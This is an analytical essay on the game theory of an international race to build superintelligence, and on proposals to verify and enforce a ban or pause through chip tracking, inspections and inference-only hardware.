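*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the first formal model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some upper limit, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster.

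A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chose perfect safety, the runner-up could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8. It would do so, because a nearly 80% chance of success is better than the nothing it gets from losing. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety level until overtaking no longer pays. That happens at 0.2, where the runner-up could get ahead only by accepting certain disaster. In general,

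leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.2 thus produces an 80% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.9 only a 10% chance. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 2:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
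|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two, with enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five, with enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much safety it has to give up to win. Without that information, it can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, and it might take a risk in a race it was going to win anyway. When enmity is low and capability matters little, however, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' strengths than for each to know only its own.

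The effects of parity, enmity and knowledge are more informative than the percentages, which should not be read as forecasts. The percentages are so high partly because a disaster in this model is never worse than losing to a hated rival, so a team with an enmity of 1 has nothing to lose by taking risks.

Inspections can be compatible with the finding about knowledge, because under a treaty a government needs to know whether its rival is keeping the agreement, not how good the rival's researchers are. Inspectors who could verify compliance without revealing the researchers' ability would reassure the government without adding to the temptation. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that too much secrecy makes trust harder to build.

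### Four possible worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case that restraint could be stable. It is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Readers have reason to check the paper's assumptions, and the appendix gives enough detail to do so.

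Two states again choose between racing and pausing, and *W* and *C* have the same meanings as in the example above. The model adds a capability gap, Δ, which is how far the leader is ahead, and an uncertainty, σ. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>)

where e is about 2.718. Equal states each have a 50% chance. With σ at 0.1, a lead of 0.2 raises the leader's chance to 88%. A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of an extra 0.15 in capability, so one of two equal states would win about 82% of the time by racing alone.

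Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and that pausing carries none. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, including one by Katja Grace and colleagues with a median of 5%, and an older one that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. The figure is a judgement somewhere between the two. They also use it to set how much speed a state gains by racing, though there is no obvious reason the risk and the gain in speed should be the same number.

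A state should pause if *C* is high enough, but how high depends on what its rival does. Let *r* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e<sup>−0.15/σ</sup>) × *r* − 1

and should pause even if the rival races if

*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W* / 0.15) × (e<sup>0.15/σ</sup> − 1) × *r* − 1

Each state has its own pair of thresholds, because the laggard faces a stronger rival than the leader does. Together, these thresholds produce four "worlds". The table shows where each occurs when *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1.

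| World | Stable outcome | *C* if the states are equal | *C* if one leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 1.35 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 1.59 to 8.86 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.86 | Above 3.56 |

In subversion, the laggard takes the risk because it would probably lose otherwise, while the leader has little to gain from doing so because it would probably win anyway. With *C* at 2 and a lead of 0.2, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, and the risk of catastrophe is about 6%.

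The results partly support the case for lengthening the United States' lead. According to Rendall and colleagues, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let America use some of it to work on safety. The leader in the model does that once *C* is above 1.35. But the laggard doesn't show restraint until *C* reaches 3.56, whereas equal states that trust each other can both pause once *C* reaches 1.59. Near-parity is therefore more dangerous than a clear lead when states expect the worst of each other, but it can be safer when they have an agreement they believe in.

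A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier. For equal states, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. More uncertainty also makes restraint easier. With σ at 0.2 and *W* at 1, the thresholds fall to 0.76 and 2.16, because a state that races alone wins only 68% of the time.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula it measures how much luck decides the winner. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always builds superintelligence. A chance that nobody could succeed would reduce both the prize and the danger, and the model doesn't show which effect would be larger.

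The trust range is much wider here than in the two-state example, where it runs only from 2.33 to 2.83. This is because only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe in this model. If one of two equal states is already racing, the risk of catastrophe is about 12%. If the other joins, the risk rises only to 15%, while the joining state's chance of winning rises from 18% to 50%. A state would need to fear catastrophe very much to stay out. In the two-state example, joining a race nearly doubles the total risk, so a lower *C* is enough to deter a state from joining. Reality is probably somewhere between the two models. A loser might carry on and build a dangerous system of its own, as Roussel and colleagues concede, but two states that use similar methods would tend to fail or succeed together.

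A "pause" in their model is temporary. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely and collects the full prize. The results are therefore relevant to a conditional prohibition like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence. Under a permanent ban, neither state would ever get the prize, so a government that wanted it badly would have more reason to cheat.

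### Trust and the winner's advantage

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing should see the situation as a trust dilemma. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence could overpower every other state, including nuclear powers. If that is true, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government.

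They add that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Fast growth is also the hardest kind to control. This is a strong point because it links two numbers that are separate in the other models. If *W* is close to 1, the risk of racing is probably well above 15%. Doubling each racer's risk to 30% in the two-state example lowers the boundaries from 2.33 and 2.83 to about 0.67 and 1.17, even though the winner still takes everything.

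Katzke and Futerman illustrate a trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that even imperfect verification could give states enough confidence to hold back. But that conclusion depends on how much better mutual restraint is than the alternatives. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to think its rival at least 50% likely to hold back. In the two-state example with *C* at 2.5, the threshold is 63%.

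A government could decide to race while fully aware of the danger. Suppose the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it doesn't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own country's survival will build it. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to less than 10% would reverse the decision without changing anybody's values.

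The assumption that the leading state gains a decisive advantage may be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that AI many generations ahead of a rival's might overwhelm the rival, but AI one generation ahead might not. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to manufacture. A rival could steal the leading model, too. The paper puts AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, where only level 5 would reliably keep out the most capable governments. An intelligence explosion might open up a large enough lead, but it would make loss of control more likely, and a state that lost control of its AI would have no advantage.

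They admit that none of this is conclusive, though America's short lead over China fits their view.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. They then lower the 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers of a race, and the 4 to 3 to reflect doubts about a decisive advantage. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still yields as much as restraint against a rival that holds back, and more against one that races, so a cautious government could still choose to race. They therefore also rely on the extra benefits of cooperation, and on a country's ability to make its rival less likely to race by not racing itself.

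Leonard Dung is an author of this paper, the model with four worlds and the paper on the triple risk of a race, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from unconnected teams.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could also hold back because it expects its rival to sabotage any attempt to race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.

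They reject a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want the very abilities that a moratorium would restrict, such as hacking, and without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They think the threat of sabotage is more reliable because it requires no trust. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance could climb a ladder of responses:

1. Spy on the project to find out what to target.
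2. Covertly tamper with its training data, model or chips.
3. Openly attack the computers that run its cooling or power supply.
4. Bomb its data centres.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Deterrence makes racing alone less attractive. In the two-state example with *C* at 2, racing against a pausing rival is worth 0.55, compared with 0.50 for a mutual pause. Suppose a racer whose project is sabotaged ends up with 0.30, because it has wasted money and fallen behind. A 20% chance of sabotage would then remove the advantage of racing. If *C* were 0, racing alone would be worth 0.85, and the chance would have to be about 64%. Deterring leaders who fear catastrophe less therefore requires a higher chance of sabotage.

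Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the great powers' situation, because data centres are hard to protect. Burying one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and insiders and hackers could still get at it. But Hendrycks and colleagues think governments should make the standoff safer by telling each other which actions would provoke which response, putting data centres far from cities and keeping advanced chips away from terrorists. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each side has to be able to see what the other is doing and sabotage it.

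The main objection is that the threat may not be credible. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks harmless. A training run for a superintelligent system may look much like one for a better chatbot. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction would be even less willing to risk a war over it.

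History mostly supports the objection. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but did not do so. The precedents for sabotage include Allied attacks on Germany's wartime nuclear research and a cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment, but neither Germany nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. These cases make the lower rungs of the ladder believable, but they are weak evidence that anyone would bomb an American or Chinese data centre. Rendall and colleagues point out, however, that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a state might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively. By then, sabotage might be too late. A threat that leaders would carry out only in an emergency could also start a war by mistake.

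Sabotage also can't stop ideas from spreading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better methods and chips don't depend on a few giant buildings, so deterrence could probably delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently.

MAIM is only partly an alternative to a treaty. A state has to know what its rival is building before it can decide whether to sabotage the project, and the same knowledge would also help it check whether the rival was keeping an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Deterrence makes much more sense as a way to punish cheating than as the only thing preventing a race.

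### What the models leave out

The models can show which beliefs would make restraint stable, but not whether those beliefs are true. Nobody has measured *W* or *C*. Two advisers who agree on every formula in the two-state example could still give their governments opposite advice if one put *C* at 2 and the other at 3. The evidence on whether people can control superintelligence is too weak to settle even the 15% figure.

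Most of the models have only two players. That is a fair simplification for now, since few countries besides the United States and China have enough chips and researchers, but it will become less fair if building superintelligence gets cheaper. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, going from two ignorant teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%. Trust also gets harder with more rivals. If a state thinks each of five rivals is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all five will is only 59%.

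A state's decisions are also shaped by groups with different interests. A company may collect the profits of winning while the public bears most of the harm from a catastrophe, so the company's *C* is lower than its country's. If the company persuades the government that losing to China would be a disaster, it raises the *W* that the government acts on. A president who faces an election within four years may also care more about a lead this year than about a catastrophe in ten years. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge these "nested games" but leave them out.

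They also have each state make a single choice between racing and pausing, whereas real governments could reconsider every month. A pause that was stable at first might break down once further safety work brought little improvement and each side began to worry that the other was about to resume. Real governments could also choose something in between, such as Amodei's controlled pace. Roussel and colleagues expect this could be rational under very specific circumstances, but haven't modelled it.

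Leaders act on what they believe *C* to be, and they may be badly wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A leader who believed it would regard defeat as at least as bad as catastrophe. In the two-state example, with *W* at 1, that leader's *C* would be zero or less, so the leader would always race.

Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are moving the other way. They cite the 2023 open letter, polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at that year's AI safety summit in Britain, and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is about experts and the public, and it predates the Trump administration, which has opposed binding rules. The talks between Washington and Beijing in late 2026 suggest that both governments now take the danger somewhat more seriously, though it is unclear how seriously.

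One leader's mistake is enough to end a pause. Suppose *C* is 3, and one of two equal states knows this while the other thinks it is 1. The first state pauses whatever its rival does, and the second races. The second state's expected payoff is then 0.40, less than the 0.50 it would have had from a mutual pause, and the first state's is −0.45.

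## Whether a ban could be kept

Even if two governments both wanted to pause, they would have to keep the pause going for years, and many people think that is impossible. They believe somebody always builds a technology once it is feasible and enough people want it, a view Mechanize holds about automation.

### Technologies people gave up

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, challenged this belief in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. She listed technologies that people had slowed or abandoned despite their apparent value, including nuclear power, the genetic modification of humans and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). AI Impacts, the research group she co-founded, later studied several cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations. One was the challenge trial, in which researchers test a vaccine by deliberately infecting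 volunteers. Such trials might have sped up the first COVID-19 vaccines, and tens of thousands of people offered to take part, but no country ran one before the vaccines were in use.

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that restraint has been more common than people think, partly because a technology that nobody built leaves little trace. Most people could name several countries that have nuclear weapons, but far fewer know that Sweden and Switzerland once had programmes to develop them and gave up.

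These cases refute the claim that people *always* build what is feasible and wanted. Saying that Sweden can't have wanted the bomb enough would save the claim only by making it true by definition. The cases are weaker evidence about AI, because Grace and Maas were looking for restraint, so their examples can't show how often it succeeds, and many are delays that may yet end. They are more useful for working out when restraint lasts.

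### Five precedents

Restraint seems to depend mostly on how badly people want the technology, how easily others can detect it, and whether building it requires scarce resources.

| Case | Demand | Detection | Bottleneck | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Strong among scientists, not yet commercial | Fairly easy in a small field | None | A seven-month pause, then safety rules |
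| Human cloning | Weak | Hard before a birth | Donated eggs and skilled embryologists | No confirmed case |
| Biological weapons | Moderate | Hard | None, since vaccine makers use similar equipment | Most countries complied, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Nuclear weapons | Strong | Fairly easy | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Nine countries have them |
| Mirror life | Weak | Hard | Mirror-image molecules that few laboratories can make | Nobody has built it |
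| Superintelligence | Very strong | Easy for huge training runs, hard for research | Advanced chips | Unknown |

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that required stronger containment for riskier work. The US government relaxed its version of the rules over the next few years, as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

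The Asilomar pause worked among a few hundred scientists who mostly knew one another. It ended before gene splicing was a business. Genentech, the first major company to exploit the technique, was founded in 1976. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but that commercial rivals rarely do. Asilomar is therefore a poor precedent for companies that now earn billions from AI, although it is a good one for what AI researchers might have done in 2010.

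After Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, dozens of countries banned human cloning. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by much the same method, so technical difficulty is probably not the only reason there are no human clones. But hardly anyone needs a clone, and couples who cannot conceive have other options. Also in 2018, another Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, revealed that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls. Most of his profession opposed this, but one determined person was enough to break the consensus. A society can survive a few violations of a ban on cloning or gene editing, but perhaps not even one of a ban on superintelligence.

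The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits countries from having biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, then expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992. Western intelligence agencies learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Without inspections, a ban on AI research could also be broken in secret, because a small team working on better training methods looks like any other software team.

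Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging case of restraint on a technology that countries strongly wanted. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, more than half a century after the non-proliferation treaty came into force. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. American promises to defend Germany, Japan and others also helped limit the spread by reducing those countries' need for bombs of their own. The treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would also bind the countries leading in AI. Those countries would, however, be forgoing something they do not yet have, which is usually easier than disarming.

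Mirror life would resemble superintelligence most closely in its dangers. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and all known organisms build their proteins from left-handed ingredients. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed ones. Immune systems might fail to recognise it and it might have few natural enemies, so it could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards creating such organisms, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should do so. Drug companies have some use for mirror-image molecules because they last longer in the body, but chemists can make these without a living mirror cell. As with proposals to build only tool AI, people could keep much of the benefit without the most dangerous system. But no one can yet build mirror bacteria and nobody stands to earn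 a fortune from them, so the restraint is untested.

None of the five cases had both the commercial and the military demand that AI has. The nuclear case comes closest, and it suggests that a technology in strong demand can be held back for decades, though imperfectly, if it depends on something scarce that inspectors can count.

### Chips as the scarce material

Controlling advanced chips could help enforce a ban, as controlling uranium does for nuclear weapons. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three firms make that memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday add in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that ASML gets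 its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss, and that shipping each machine takes 20 lorries and three cargo planes.

To make frontier chips secretly, a government would have to reproduce most of this supply chain without anyone noticing, which *How to Catch a GPU* considers infeasible today. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Berkeley statistician William Fithian explains that China has tried harder than any other country to make its own chips and can build the second-best type of printing machine, but still needs parts from abroad. He says a few governments could therefore control the supply of new chips. Their control will weaken if China succeeds in making its own.

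The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* applies the nuclear inspection system to AI. Large data centres would be the declared sites, inspectors would count chips instead of nuclear material, and a new agency would make visits, some at short notice. The post also proposes that the United States and China limit the gigawatts of data centre capacity they build. This limit would be crude but easy to check, because satellites can detect the buildings and the heat they give off.

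Anthropic is less optimistic, and has said that AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo, according to Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Both views are partly right. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A missile silo has only one use, so finding one tells an inspector most of what matters. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size of a country's computing resources, the details of its training runs and the uses of its finished models as separate things to verify, and counting chips verifies only the first.

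### MIRI's draft agreement

Researchers at MIRI, Soares's institute, published the most detailed plan for a ban in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The two governments would be the first members of its executive council, and each could use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other. The coalition would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model:

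| Training operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval or monitoring |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Only with the coalition's approval and monitoring |
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |

The limits are very strict. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the upper limit, and Aguirre's cap is a thousand times that limit. Scher and colleagues chose low figures because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. The agreement would let people keep using existing models.

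To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Owners would have to report their chips, and police and intelligence agencies would look for unreported ones using sales records, data on electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the same computing power in other chips, outside a monitored facility.

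That chip limit helps enforce the upper threshold more than the lower one. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but only a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup>. A small company could therefore exceed the lower threshold without owning enough chips to trigger an inspection.

Inspectors in the monitored facilities would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones, and at first they would need continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later take over some of this work, but *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that most schemes for enforcing rules inside a chip are still policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build. If governments did not trust the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and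 let inspectors from rival states confirm that they were off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort because it would deprive everyone of existing models and make the ban much more expensive.

The agreement would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect, but it would exempt safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

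AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a more intrusive check. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies, with access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could then check compliance with rules that counting chips can't verify, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. Companies would hate to show their trade secrets to a rival country, and the method would not cover undisclosed laboratories. It would work best on today's leading companies, which are also the most likely to build superintelligence soon.

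Scher and colleagues think the ban would have to cover every country. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between only the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years. The coalition would offer other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses. It would refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out, and could impose sanctions and visa bans on them. If a country outside the coalition was working towards superintelligence, members could take further steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The draft does not specify those steps, but they would presumably include the kinds of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

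The agreement would have large drawbacks, which Scher and colleagues admit. The world would forgo some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also accept that governments could abuse the new powers, though they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more. They see no political will for the agreement yet, so they suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

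Proponents of the ban want it to last until alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and experts agree that their methods work, which could take decades. They concede that it might not last that long. Leaders might one day have to choose between trusting that nobody was secretly building superintelligence and abandoning the agreement to build it themselves. To keep the agreement, they would need very good evidence that the other side was complying, but that evidence would probably be getting worse every year.

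### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 a team of 26 researchers from several universities published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause. MIRI's draft would let factories go on making chips that can train frontier models, as long as inspectors could track them. A hardwired pause would stop their production:

1. Manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models.
2. Governments find and register the existing ones, and inspectors check that nobody is training with them.
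3. Manufacturers make "inference-only" chips, which can run approved models but are useless in practice for training new ones.
4. Owners retire the old chips as the new ones arrive.

Inference-only chips, which are meant to run models but not train them, are possible because the two tasks require different operations. To answer a question, a chip only has to apply the billions of numbers in a finished model. Training also requires working out how each number should change and then changing it, and an inference-only chip restricts the operations needed for this. Some designs build one model's numbers permanently into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them because a better model soon makes them obsolete. Eichengreen and colleagues point out that they would stay useful for longer during a pause.

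David Krueger, one of the paper's authors, says these chips could not advance the frontier even if somebody stole them or smuggled them abroad (Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*). That would make inspections much easier, because once the old chips were gone, inspectors could concentrate on a few factories instead of examining what every data centre was doing. Companies could also keep selling AI, which would remove a major reason to oppose the pause.

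But AI could still improve during the pause. People could get more out of an approved model by giving it longer to work on each problem or by writing better software around it. They could also use it to help invent better training methods, which they could try on hidden chips or save until the pause ends. The hardwired pause therefore needs limits on research almost as much as MIRI's draft does.

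Finding the existing chips would be the hardest practical task in the first few years. Krueger reports that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of them. Fithian is confident because businesses leave long paper trails when they buy expensive equipment, partly to deduct the cost from their taxes. This argument is convincing for ordinary companies but less so for a government that wants to hide its own chips, since it can falsify its records.

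Losing track of even 0.1% of the world's computing power could leave a lot missing. If the total equals 20 million H100s, 0.1% is 20,000 H100s. Fithian says that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. If each chip did as much work as an H100 at full speed, the training took about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which 20,000 H100s could match in about 19 months. In practice the missing chips would probably belong to many owners who had each lost track of a few, and a cheat would have to gather them in one place, power them and keep them secret. But as Scher and colleagues argue, the danger depends on the number of missing chips, not their share of the total.

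The two Berkeley professors interviewed by Nautilus, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, think a pause could last about ten years if the United States and China both wanted one. Fithian says the tools for checking that chips are not training a model are still in development. He thinks the scale of frontier training makes up for this, because anyone cheating would have to divert more than 100,000 chips for months while pretending to use them for something else. He also says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

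In Mint, three of the authors answer the objection that a government would be tempted to cheat. They argue that the two countries would face the same decision repeatedly, so a government that cheated for a quick gain could lose all the later benefits of cooperation. That is a good reason to comply if the gain from cheating is modest, but a poor one if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the other for good, because the other would have no later chance to punish it. The three acknowledge that leaders may lack the patience to keep cooperating, and warn that companies with approved models would become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

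### When to stop

Supporters of a pause disagree about when it should begin. In Plan A, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the same group that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then negotiate something like Plan A or MIRI's agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

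Pausing late gives everyone better AI in the meantime, but it makes it easier for a cheater to succeed. Negotiators over Iran's nuclear programme used the idea of breakout time, which is how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb if it broke its promises. The 2015 deal lengthened Iran's from two or three months to about a year. *AI Breakout Time* applies the idea to AI and argues that a pause at a higher level of ability leaves less warning, because models that are better at AI research can help someone build a dangerous system sooner. Scher and colleagues would also stop earlier, because once a model can automate AI research, inspectors have to watch how people use it as well as how they train its successors.

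Breakout time also shrinks if countries keep adding chips during the pause. If a secret advance would take 12 months with a country's initial chips, and its computing power doubles every year, the same advance would take only three months two years later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that governments would then have to pay for more monitoring to deter cheating, and that cooperation can collapse when the cost exceeds what they are willing to pay. A hardwired pause largely avoids this problem, since only the stock of inference-only chips would grow, but MIRI's draft is more vulnerable to it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and the chip industry, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence.

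Unused chips could also make the end of a pause dangerous, because developers would have far more computing power than when they stopped. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds up the risk of disaster month by month in a model of one developer. In this model, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.03 to the total, because the existing AI model could still cause harm, but removes 0.20 later. A pause that begins after about the thirteenth month adds more risk than it removes. This result assumes that risk rises in proportion to the speed of progress. If risk rises faster, the rush to catch up after a pause could be worse than estimated.

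### A cap that loosens every year

The main weakness of any fixed cap, including Aguirre's, is that training keeps getting more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a cap permits

*g*<sup>*t*</sup> times as much effective training

as it did at the start. With threefold improvement a year, the factor after five years is 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243. With sixfold improvement it is 6<sup>5</sup>, or 7,776. A developer who obeyed MIRI's upper limit throughout could at the threefold rate train a model in the fifth year that would have taken about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the start, around 12 times as many as GPT-4. At the same rate, it would take a little over six years before a model as good as Astra was legal to train. At the sixfold rate it would take just under four.

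Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of the research group Epoch AI. It found that the computation needed to reach a given performance in predicting text had halved about every 8 months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, the fastest rate in that range gives a gain of about 4,100 times and the slowest about 20 times. A sixfold rate is slightly above the range, but it is still worth considering because the study covered pretraining and did not count later improvements in reinforcement learning, and because AI now helps to do the research. Epoch's later work, which compares models on many different tests, also found a faster rate than the 2024 study.

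The gains under a strict cap might be smaller than any of these figures. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured improvement came from methods that help more as training runs get larger, so efficiency had improved much more slowly for small models. A cap would keep every legal run small and prevent researchers from testing new ideas at full scale, which is often how they find out whether an idea works. But progress can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

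If the threefold rate continued for five years, the coalition would have to cut its upper limit from 10<sup>24</sup> operations to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> to keep permitted models at the same level. The chip limit would become a problem sooner, because it would have to fall from sixteen H100s to less than one after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues say that home computers would eventually be dangerous, that it might be impossible to monitor them, and that it would be wrong to try.

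They propose banning research that makes training more efficient. They call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no alternative, because AI improves through both computing power and better methods, and limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. They are right that a long ban needs something of this kind. But the ban would depend more each year on the research limits, which are the part of the agreement that inspectors can verify least well.

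Eichengreen and colleagues say a hardwired pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast efficiency improves. Efficiency gains threaten their plan less than they threaten a cap, because an inference-only chip can't train a frontier model however good the methods become. But better methods would still help anyone with hidden training chips. They also suggest internationally run scientific preserves, where researchers could use training chips for declared and transparent work. Such a preserve might help alignment research a great deal, but if it published better training methods, people violating the ban could learn them too.

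### What inspectors would catch

| Violation | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Building a secret factory for frontier chips | Very high today, lower if other countries learn to make the key machines |
| Training a frontier model in a declared data centre | High if inspectors have physical access |
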